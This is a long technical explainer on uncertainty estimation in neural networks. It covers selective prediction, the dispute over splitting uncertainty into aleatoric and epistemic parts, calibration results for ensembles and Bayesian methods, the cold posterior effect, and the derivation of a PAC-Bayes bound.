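Selective prediction ranks cases by an uncertainty score and refers the most uncertain ones to a person. The share the classifier keeps is the coverage, and its error rate on that share is the selective risk. In the earlier example of 200 predictions, keeping only the more confident half lowers the error rate from 30% to 20%. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If the classifier referred cases at random, the curve would be flat at the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this flat line as the baseline for judging scores.

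The best score depends on the purpose. With two classes, predictive entropy ranks cases in the same order as the averaged classifier's confidence, but mutual information can rank them very differently. Mutual information is zero for input A, so A would be among the last cases referred, even if the classifier is wrong on half of all such inputs. Predictive entropy is therefore the natural score for catching errors. It is less suitable for active learning because it also selects inputs like A, where the network would learn little from another label.

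The most common summary of the curve is the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that it gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If one of ten predictions is wrong and it has the highest confidence, the selective risk averaged over the ten possible coverages is 0.29. Moving the error to second place lowers the average by 0.10, but moving it from ninth place to tenth lowers it by only 0.01. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, including those referred. Moving the error down one place then always lowers the average by 0.01. Replacing AURC with their measure, AUGRC, changed the ranking of the methods they compared on five of six datasets.

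AUROC measures only how well the score ranks inputs, so a classifier that is wrong on 3% of inputs and one that is wrong on 30% can have the same AUROC. Researchers also use AUROC to judge how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs, as in the earlier test with clothing and digits.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's AUROC for ranking errors, and only a few beat that network on accuracy measured over all coverages. A distribution over weights therefore did little to improve referral on this dataset. Two methods that train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, without sampling weights, ranked errors considerably better. However, they were less accurate, and they lost this advantage when the researchers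 required similar accuracy.

### Why ranking and calibration come apart

As the earlier table showed, recalibration can correct the stated probabilities without changing the order of the cases, and the risk–coverage curve depends only on that order. Temperature scaling always preserves the order when there are two classes. It can swap some cases when there are more, but *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that such adjustments rarely change the ranking much. In the ImageNet comparison, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation greatly reduced the ECE but ranked errors only about as well as the ordinary network.

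Mutual information is not a probability, so it cannot be calibrated directly. To convert a value such as 0.64 nats into a chance of error, a developer has to measure how often the classifier errs on labelled cases with similar values.

### The dispute over splitting uncertainty in two

The equation that splits predictive entropy is exact. The dispute is over whether its two parts deserve the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

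Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between the draws rather than ignorance. Suppose the draws for an input C spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, a common way to represent knowing nothing. The mutual information is only 0.19 nats and the expected entropy is 0.50, although one would expect all the uncertainty to be epistemic. The mutual information is more than three times as high for input B, where the draws are split between two confident answers.

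The expected entropy is also an estimate, based on what the network has learned so far. If the true probability for C is 0.99, unlimited data would reduce the predictive entropy from 0.69 to 0.056, a drop of 0.64, but the mutual information, which estimates that drop, was only 0.19. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found large errors of this kind even in very simple models with exact Bayesian inference. The errors shrank as the number of observations grew, so the split is least reliable when data are scarce, which is when people most want to know whether to collect more.

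Other formulas solve some of these problems. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance of each class instead of the entropy. For B, this gives 0.01 aleatoric and 0.24 epistemic, which is similar to the entropy split. Unlike mutual information, the epistemic part does not change when all the draws shift by the same amount. But for C it gives 0.17 aleatoric and 0.08 epistemic, so complete ignorance still counts as mostly aleatoric. Another proposal averages the KL divergence between pairs of draws, so it does not use the averaged prediction as a stand-in for the true model. This measure has no upper limit, so a few extremely confident draws can dominate it. It is 2.3 nats for B and would rise to 3.4 if the draws gave 0.999 and 0.001.

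The split also depends on the choice of features and prior. Heiss and colleagues give the example of using only a house's price and size to predict whether it will sell within a month. Houses with the same price and size have different outcomes, so the aleatoric uncertainty is high, but adding the location would explain much of the difference. The prior matters most where there are few data. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to one point, doubling the spread of the prior would double the spread of the prediction at *x* = 2 from 1.6 to 3.2, with the same data.

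The approximation to the posterior can even change whether uncertainty is classed as epistemic or aleatoric. Haußmann and colleagues trained networks on two interlocking crescents of points, with all the points in a central square removed. Uncertainty inside the square comes from a lack of data, so it should be epistemic. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo separated it cleanly from the uncertainty where the classes overlap, but with a mean-field network it appeared as aleatoric. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square. The increase in uncertainty was mostly aleatoric with several separately trained networks, but mostly epistemic with a Laplace approximation.

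In large networks, the aleatoric and epistemic parts often carry nearly the same information. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between them for all 12 methods to which the split applied. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for at most 0.45 in a related decomposition. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that in practice aleatoric scores detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores do, and epistemic scores predict disagreement between human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither the entropy split nor the one alternative it tested separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

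One reply is that a poor estimate can still be useful. In the active learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues reviewed, choosing examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by predictive entropy, although predictive entropy was the better estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They explain that mutual information tracks how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the network's weights, and active learning needs only this short-run quantity. They propose dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action for a given decision. The reducible part is the expected fall in that loss after collecting specified new data. For 0-1 loss, this uncertainty is one minus the confidence.

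JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, keeps the distinction and corrects each part separately. One constant rescales all the scores, as in temperature scaling, and another stretches or shrinks the draws' distances from their mean score. Suppose one class leads the other by 1 point in one draw and 3 in another. The averaged probability is 0.84. Doubling the distances from the mean changes the leads to 0 and 4 and the average to 0.74. If both draws had a lead of 2, the average would stay at 0.88. JUCAL picks the two constants that minimise log loss on labelled data. Across several text classification tasks, it cut log loss by up to 15% compared with existing methods. This shows that disagreement between draws contains useful information, but not that the two parts measure what they are named for, because log loss depends only on the averaged prediction.

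A third option is to use a separate tool for each task. The best detector of unfamiliar images in the ImageNet comparison measured how far an image lay from the training data in the network's internal representation. Its scores were almost unrelated to those of an ordinary network, which captured label ambiguity about as well as any method. However, the researchers had tuned the detector on the same kind of image corruption used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was more severe.

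### When every draw makes the same mistake

Mutual information is zero whenever the draws agree, whether they are right or wrong. They can all be wrong together if they rely on the same misleading feature. Suppose that in the training X-rays, a mark left by one hospital's portable scanner predicts pneumonia better than the lungs do. Networks that use the mark give the correct class a probability of 0.99, and networks that use the lungs give it 0.95. After 1,000 training examples, the likelihood is higher for the networks that use the mark by a factor of (0.99/0.95)<sup>1000</sup>, or nearly 10<sup>18</sup>. Even exact Bayesian inference would then give almost no probability to the networks that use the lungs, unless the prior strongly favoured them. When a pneumonia patient arrives without the mark, every draw gives "no pneumonia" a probability of 0.99. The mutual information is 0 and the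 predictive entropy is only 0.056 nats, so both scores would rank this wrong prediction among the most trustworthy. Drawing more networks or adding training data with the same mark would not help.

In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) report a possible example. They trained a Bayesian image classifier to tell real videos from fakes made by four programs, then tested it on fakes from a fifth. They repeated this with each program left out in turn.

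| Program left out of training | Accuracy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 98% | 0.074 | 0.036 |
| Face2Face | 91% | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Neural Textures | 71% | 0.252 | 0.151 |
| FaceShifter | 47% | 0.246 | 0.142 |
| FaceSwap | 18% | 0.193 | 0.090 |

Disagreement was lowest for the program on which the classifier did best, as it should be. But it was also lower for FaceSwap, where the classifier was usually wrong, than for Face2Face, where it was usually right. Perhaps the networks had all learned to look for traces that FaceSwap does not leave, though the experiment did not test this. Sending the videos with the highest mutual information to a person first would have tended to select Face2Face fakes before FaceSwap ones, and this problem could be found only with labelled FaceSwap videos.

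## How well calibrated Bayesian neural networks are in experiments

Temperature scaling is the natural baseline for calibration experiments because it takes very little computation. It divides the network's scores by a number called the temperature, which the developer chooses to minimise log loss on labelled examples kept out of training. In a single network, this changes the confidence but not the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

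In 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues, a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 0.165. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.013, and it reduced the ECE of two ImageNet classifiers from about 0.06 to 0.02. The experiments also showed that overconfidence can develop late in training. The error rate on unseen images was still falling, but the log loss rose because the network was becoming far too confident when it picked the wrong class.

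Not all newer networks have this problem. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (the small sliding filters used in the networks that Guo and colleagues tested). A Bayesian method that is better calibrated than an uncorrected network from 2017 may therefore be solving a problem that a newer architecture doesn't have, or that adjusting a single number can fix.

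### Corrupted images

A temperature suits the kind of data on which the developer chose it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when the data change. They compared ordinary networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and deep ensembles on images, text and advertising clicks. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, called members, trained separately from different random starts. For the image tests, the researchers added noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity.

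Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated confidence on clean images. As the corruption increased, calibration got worse for every method, and temperature scaling soon fell behind methods that average the predictions of several networks. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and about five members were enough to get most of the benefit. Variational inference did well on small image datasets but was hard to get working on larger ones.

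One likely reason is that temperature scaling softens every prediction by the same rule, while averaging lowers confidence most where the networks disagree. If five networks all give the same class a probability of 0.98, so does their average. If three of them give one class 0.98 on a blurred image and the other two give a second class 0.98, the average probability of the first class is only about 0.6.

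In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated each run with five random seeds and used only the most severe corruptions. They also measured how well each method's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

They mainly studied BatchEnsemble, a substitute for a deep ensemble that uses fewer weights. Its members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales the rows and columns with its own short lists of numbers. For a matrix with 512 rows and columns, four separate members need 1,048,576 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 266,240.

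| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.888 |

The deep ensemble has a very low ECE on clean images, but the comparison did not include temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues had used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.046 to 0.008, so better calibration on clean images is a weak reason to train several networks. The gains in accuracy and on corrupted images are better reasons, but the ensemble still classified only 57.5% of the corrupted images correctly. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on them was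 about 78%.

BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network. On corrupted images, the mutual information between the class and the choice of member was 0.008, against 0.176 for the deep ensemble. In a separate test on MNIST digits, its four members had nearly identical weights and predictions. However, BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported stronger results with larger networks and much longer training. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) also reports better results. In regression on tabular data, BatchEnsemble's errors were about as small as those of deep ensembles, and its log loss under distribution shift was only slightly worse.

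The advantage of deep ensembles also varies with the type of data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that take graphs, such as molecules, as input. In standard image experiments, an ensemble assigns roughly 20% more likelihood to test examples than a single network does, but for graph classification the improvement was below 1%. Increasing the ensemble from five members to ten made almost no difference, and the gains were just as small under distribution shift.

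### Sampling the posterior at great cost

Variational inference and dropout only approximate the posterior, so their weak results might come from the approximation rather than from Bayesian averaging itself. To find out, Izmailov and colleagues (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on modern networks using hundreds of specialised processors. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, 2025) estimate that HMC on CIFAR-10 took more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with a few hundred at most for ordinary training.

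On data similar to the training data, the HMC samples gave better predictions than ordinary training and deep ensembles. Deep ensembles also came closer to HMC's predictions than mean-field variational inference did, although ensembles were not designed to match the posterior. But on corrupted images, HMC often did worse than ordinary training.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a follow-up by Izmailov and other colleagues, explained why. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The weights attached to them therefore have no effect on the training predictions, and their posterior stays as wide as the prior. Suppose 100 such pixels feed into one hidden unit and each weight has a spread of 0.1. If noise raises these pixels to 0.5, the unit's input changes by a different random amount in each draw, with a spread of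 0.5 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.5. In an ordinary network, training with a penalty on large weights pulls the unused weights to zero, so noise in these pixels does no harm.

Approximating the posterior more accurately can't solve this problem, because the exact posterior has it too. The follow-up instead proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This prior improved robustness to some corruptions.

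Some researchers have since doubted that even these long runs explored the whole posterior. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), which compares nine methods on sleep recordings, still calls it an open question whether approximate Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability when the data change.

### The cold posterior effect

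If the prior and the likelihood are both right, Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average, and altering the posterior should only make them worse. Wenzel and colleagues found the opposite in 2020. They raised the posterior density to the power 1/*T* and rescaled it:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto \bigl(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}.$$

Setting the temperature *T* to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and lowering *T* concentrates the posterior on the most probable weights. This temperature applies to the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which applies to the scores. In tests on an image classifier and a film-review classifier, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way. The best predictions came from values of *T* far below 1, which give a "cold" posterior.

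*Priors Matter* (2025) also reports the effect outside classification, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In tests with five temperatures and 50 random seeds, agents playing simple video games generally scored better at lower temperatures.

McLatchie and colleagues (2025) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that, under certain conditions, the temperature hardly affects predictions once the sample is large enough. These conditions may not hold for neural networks, which often have more weights than training examples. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the effect of temperature on neural networks' predictions.

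**Data augmentation** is one proposed explanation for the cold posterior effect, in which sharpening the posterior improves predictions. Developers often train image networks on flipped and cropped copies of each image. The usual training code averages the log loss over the copies, so ten copies count as one example. If the copies contain some additional evidence, this likelihood is too weak, and sharpening the posterior compensates. Izmailov and colleagues found almost no cold posterior effect when they ran HMC without augmentation, which supports this explanation. But Nabarro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks and the Cold Posterior Effect*, constructed likelihoods that treat the copies properly and still found the effect.

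**Curated labels.** Aitchison (2021), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, points out that the makers of standard datasets tend to discard ambiguous images. Suppose three people would each label an image "cat" with probability 0.9, and the makers keep it only if all three agree. The probability of keeping it with the label "cat" is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 0.73. The likelihood should therefore count this label three times, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1/3 on the likelihood. Noci and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*. They produced the cold posterior effect by curating data artificially, but it did not appear in a real curated dataset.

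**Poor priors.** Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the usual Gaussian prior caused the effect, and experiments by Noci and colleagues linked the effect strongly to the prior. But better priors have had mixed results. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2022), Fortuin and colleagues designed priors to resemble the weights of trained networks. These priors weakened the effect in simple fully connected networks but slightly strengthened it in residual networks, which are commonly used for images. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also notes evidence that the effect depends on the architecture and that removing data augmentation does not always eliminate it.

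**Approximation and underfitting.** A poor approximation to the posterior could also make sharpening look useful. Mean-field posteriors can make predictions too certain, but they can also make them too variable, according to the title of *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026). Sharpening would reduce that excess variance. In *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits the data. They also show that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so using one is still Bayesian inference.

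Noci and colleagues produced the cold posterior effect separately with augmentation, artificial curation and bad priors. They concluded that a single cause or simple fix is unlikely, which fits the mixed evidence better than any one explanation. In practice, developers choose the temperature *T* by checking predictions on held-out labelled data. As in temperature scaling, a number fitted to those examples, rather than Bayes' rule, determines how confident the predictions are.

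### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble combines several networks but uses only one setting of the weights for each, while SWAG and the Laplace approximation describe the region around one trained network. Combining the two approaches should give a better approximation of the posterior. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, film reviews and a dataset of molecules, using a different type of network for each kind of data. They trained each network 30 times from different random starts and applied three methods to every copy: SWAG, a Laplace approximation for the last layer only, and a refinement of that approximation that allows non-Gaussian shapes. From these they built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members, with 200 weight draws for each Bayesian prediction.

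The Bayesian methods almost always helped a single network but usually hurt large ensembles. The results below are for CIFAR-100, using a version of the network with batch normalisation.

| Members | ECE, ordinary networks | ECE, with Laplace | Log loss, ordinary networks | Log loss, with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.949 | 0.885 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.688 | 0.717 |
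| 20 | 0.028 | 0.084 | 0.672 | 0.708 |

Accuracy was nearly the same with and without the Laplace approximation, so the difference is in the predicted probabilities. Averaging predictions lowers confidence, which corrects for overconfident members but makes an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident. Suppose two classes are equally common and two calibrated networks, relying on independent evidence, both give class A a probability of 0.8. Each piece of evidence favours A by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gives only 0.8.

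Jordahn and colleagues chose the width of the Laplace prior separately for each network using labelled validation data, which they acknowledge is a form of calibration. Some of the gain for a single network may therefore be the same as temperature scaling would give. The drop in ECE from 0.082 to 0.029 is no larger than the improvements Guo and colleagues obtained with temperature scaling, which adjusts only one number.

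Several other explanations for the poor results in large ensembles failed. Using more than 200 draws did not help, and the members' ensemble weights were almost equal when fitted to validation data. Shrinking the spread around each member improved the log loss in nearly every case, similar to the cold posterior effect. For SWAG ensembles of 5 or 10 members on CIFAR-10, an intermediate spread outperformed the ordinary deep ensemble. Ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout also remained better than ordinary deep ensembles on the film reviews and molecules, perhaps because dropout prevented overfitting during training.

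The result was different when Jordahn and colleagues tested whether the networks' uncertainty could distinguish familiar from unfamiliar data, such as CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, or film reviews from financial news. The Bayesian ensembles generally had a higher AUROC than ordinary deep ensembles at every size, but with 10 or 20 members the margin was very small and their predicted probabilities on familiar data were worse. With the settings used for most of the networks, a SWAG ensemble also needs roughly 100 times the memory of a deep ensemble with the same number of members. Jordahn and colleagues recommend ordinary deep ensembles where memory allows many members, and a last-layer Laplace approximation where it does not.

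### Newer posteriors against five-member ensembles

In *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a case in which a Bayesian method, sequential Monte Carlo, was better calibrated than a deep ensemble. The method keeps a population of weight settings and repeatedly moves them using gradients. It gives more influence to settings that fit the data well and replaces those that fit badly. For CIFAR images, the population starts from an already trained network.

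| Dataset and measure | Ordinary network | Deep ensemble of five | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.195 | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| STL-10, accuracy | 71.8% | 73.7% | 71.1% |
| STL-10, ECE | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.075 |

The ensemble was more accurate on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, it classified 76% of images correctly, against about 71% for sequential Monte Carlo. The networks tested on STL-10 had trained only on CIFAR-10, which has mostly the same classes but comes from a different source. The large difference in ECE on STL-10 therefore suggests that sequential Monte Carlo reduces overconfidence under distribution shift. It also separated CIFAR-10 images from four sets of unfamiliar images slightly better than the ensemble did, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.97 against 0.89 to 0.96.

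These results are weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than they appear. The sampler flattens the likelihood until the whole training set counts as much as one average example, which makes the distribution much wider than the posterior from Bayes' rule. Millard and colleagues call this a cold posterior, although it is the reverse of the cold posterior that Wenzel and colleagues used. The sampler's predictions also get worse if it runs too long, so Millard and colleagues stop it when the validation loss starts to rise.

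The ordinary networks were also unusually overconfident. On CIFAR-100, the five-member ensemble had an ECE of 0.141, compared with 0.019 for the one in the experiment by Jordahn and colleagues. Temperature scaling, which was not among the methods compared, would probably have removed much of the overconfidence on CIFAR images. A temperature chosen on CIFAR-10 would also have lowered confidence on STL-10, but the experiment does not show by how much.

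Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the Bayesian network itself smaller. They write each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and learn an independent Gaussian for each entry of the thin matrices. Many weights then depend on the same entries, so they vary together, which an ordinary mean-field posterior does not allow. Unlike the language-model adapters described earlier, these networks learn all their weights this way from the start. The results below are for a small language network trained on film reviews.

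| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | AUROC, news articles | Numbers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.2% | 0.490 | 0.500 | 9.9 million |
| Deep ensemble of five | 82.5% | 0.434 | 0.657 | 49.6 million |
| Mean-field posterior | 75.2% | 0.552 | 0.622 | 19.8 million |
| Low-rank posterior | 80.6% | 0.527 | 0.640 | 1.5 million |

The low-rank network clearly improved on the mean-field one and trained in 8 minutes, compared with 65 for the ensemble. But its log loss was worse than the ordinary network's, so its probabilities on familiar reviews were worse overall. The ordinary network's AUROC of 0.5 is uninformative because the test measured disagreement between draws, and a single network has none. The ordinary network's predictive entropy might have separated some of the news articles from the reviews.

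On other data, the low-rank network had clearer advantages. In forecasts of air pollution in Beijing, 79% of the measurements fell within its prediction intervals, against 31% for the ensemble, although the ensemble's average error was slightly smaller. Discarding each method's least certain 20% of forecasts reduced the low-rank network's error by 17%, the largest reduction of any method. On intensive-care records, it detected unfamiliar patients better than the ensemble but had a higher log loss. Toure and Stephens found that an ensemble of five low-rank networks was better calibrated on the film reviews than a single one.

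### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) argue in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that deep ensembles are a Bayesian method that learns the prior from the data, here by choosing the prior that maximises the evidence. This would make the ensembles' success less awkward for researchers who have treated them as a practical trick and Bayesian networks as the principled method.

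Suppose three candidate networks have likelihoods of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02. The evidence is the average likelihood under the prior, so an even prior gives 0.06. The highest possible value is 0.08, which requires a prior that puts all its probability on the first two networks. With such a prior, the posterior equals the prior because both networks have the same likelihood. If the prior gives each of the two a probability of one half, the Bayesian prediction is the average of their predictions.

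The proof applies the same reasoning to all possible weights. If every member of a deep ensemble has reached the maximum likelihood, a prior that gives each member equal probability maximises the evidence. The ensemble's average is then the exact Bayesian prediction for that prior. Earlier work had linked ensembles and Bayesian inference less closely. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) described ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging with an ordinary prior. Wild and colleagues (2024) concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train together with a term that rewards diversity. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no contradiction with their own result, because Wild and colleagues assumed a fixed prior rather than one chosen to maximise the evidence.

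The argument removes one objection to deep ensembles, but it does not explain their calibration. A prior that puts all its probability on a single best-fitting network also maximises the evidence, so by the same reasoning one ordinary network performs exact Bayesian inference, even if it is overconfident. Real training also often stops before the likelihood reaches its maximum. The prior depends on the same data as the likelihood, so it isn't a prior in the sense that PAC-Bayes bounds require. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this prior very strong, since applying Bayes' rule does not change it, and suggest that a more diverse one might work better.

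Ensembles may be well calibrated mainly because they are accurate, and disagreement between their members may matter less than researchers usually suppose. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite Abe and colleagues (2022 and 2024), who found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble had equally good uncertainty estimates.

### Recalibrating an ensemble

Temperature scaling also works on ensembles and may be necessary to calibrate them. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes conflicting evidence on whether ensembles are well calibrated without it. One large comparison of Bayesian methods found that ensembling was the most effective way to stay calibrated under distribution shift, but Rahaman and Thiery (2021) found that an ensemble is not necessarily better calibrated than its members.

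Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared two ways of choosing the temperature for ensembles of four or eight members on image, graph, tabular and text data. Fitting a separate temperature to each member before averaging improved the members' calibration on CIFAR-10 but worsened the ensemble's, as the earlier example with two calibrated networks would suggest. Fitting one shared temperature to the ensemble's averaged prediction improved the ECE on the image, tabular and text tasks, but could worsen it on the graph task.

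The gains from the shared temperature were often modest, partly because the ensembles were already well calibrated. The four-member CIFAR-10 ensemble had an ECE of 0.009 before temperature scaling, and choosing the strength of the training penalty for the whole ensemble instead of a single network reduced this to 0.006. Holding out 1–5% of the data to choose the temperature usually worked best, because a larger share left too little for training. Temperature scaling added no significant benefit when Fredsgaard and Schmidt had already used the ensemble's own validation loss to decide when to stop training.

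JUCAL, a method from Heiss and colleagues, adjusts the disagreement between an ensemble's members separately, so unlike a single temperature, it can make the ensemble more confident where its members agree and less confident where they disagree. On most of their text datasets, an ensemble of five networks corrected with JUCAL had a lower log loss than an ensemble of up to 50 corrected with a single temperature, with about a tenth of the computation per prediction. JUCAL also improved the ranking of uncertain cases.

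## How a PAC-Bayes bound is derived and calculated

A PAC-Bayes bound is a proven limit on the average error of the random classifier, which draws new weights for each prediction, whereas the calibration results in the previous section were measured on particular datasets.

### The theorem

Let $\hat R(w)$ be the empirical risk of a network with weights *w* on *n* examples, and $R(w)$ its risk. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, as 0-1 loss does. Averaging these risks over the posterior *Q* gives the random classifier's empirical risk $\hat R(Q)$ and its risk $R(Q)$.

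The PAC-Bayes-kl bound connects these two averages. Langford and Seeger proved the original version in *Bounds for Averaging Classifiers* (2001), and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, tightened it. Take any prior *P* fixed independently of the sample, and any *δ* between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − *δ* over the draw of the sample, every posterior *Q* satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

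The kl on the left, in small letters, is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *q* and *p*:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

It is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as *p* moves away from *q*. The inequality therefore limits how far the risk can be from the empirical risk. The limit tightens as the number of examples grows and loosens as the posterior moves away from the prior.

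Only the sample is random in the theorem, and its examples must be drawn independently from one population. Suppose *δ* is 0.05 and many laboratories each draw their own sample. On average, at most 5% of them will draw a sample for which some posterior violates the inequality. For the others, the inequality holds for every posterior at once, so a laboratory can study its data, train in any way it likes and choose the posterior with the lowest bound without invalidating the guarantee. The probability of at least 95% refers to drawing a sample for which the inequality holds, not to the network's confidence in its prediction for a particular image.

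Unlike the posterior, the prior cannot be chosen freely after seeing the sample. A developer who wants to try *C* priors and keep the best must list them all before seeing the sample and use *δ*/*C* in place of *δ* for each one. This adds ln *C* to the numerator, which is only 6.9 nats for 1,000 priors.

### The proof in five steps

1. **Fix the weights.** For a single network chosen before the sample, the number of errors *k* follows a binomial distribution that depends on its risk. Multiplying each binomial probability by $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(k/n\,\|\,R(w))}$ cancels the unknown risk, which leaves
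$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))}\Big]=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom nk\Big(\frac kn\Big)^{k}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)^{n-k}\le 2\sqrt n.$$
With two examples, the terms are 1, 0.5 and 1. Their sum is 2.5, and the limit is 2√2, or 2.83.

2. **Average over the prior.** Let *Z*(*S*) be the average of the same exponential over weights drawn from the prior, for one sample *S*. The prior does not depend on the sample, so we can swap the order of the two averages. The mean of *Z*(*S*) over samples is therefore also at most 2√*n*. A prior chosen by looking at the sample would break this step.

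3. **Apply Markov's inequality.** A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/*δ* times its mean with probability at most *δ*. (If more than 5% of people earned over 20 times the average income, they would earn more than everyone's income combined.) So with probability at least 1 − *δ*, *Z*(*S*) is at most 2√*n*/*δ*.

4. **Change the measure.** For any function *φ* of the weights,
$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\varphi(w)]\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[e^{\varphi(w)}\big].$$
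To see why, write the average on the right as an average over *Q* of $e^{\varphi}P/Q$, then move the logarithm inside the average, which can only lower the value. Setting *φ*(*w*) to $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))$ turns the right-hand side into KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln *Z*(*S*). The KL divergence is thus the price of replacing an average over the prior with one over the posterior.

5. **Apply Jensen's inequality.** The function kl is convex, so the kl between two averages is at most the average of the kl. This replaces the separate networks' risks with the random classifier's risks. Dividing by *n* gives the theorem.

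Maurer proved the limit in step 1 for samples of at least eight, and other researchers checked smaller samples numerically. He also extended it to any loss between 0 and 1 by showing that replacing the loss with a random 0 or 1 of the same mean never lowers the average.

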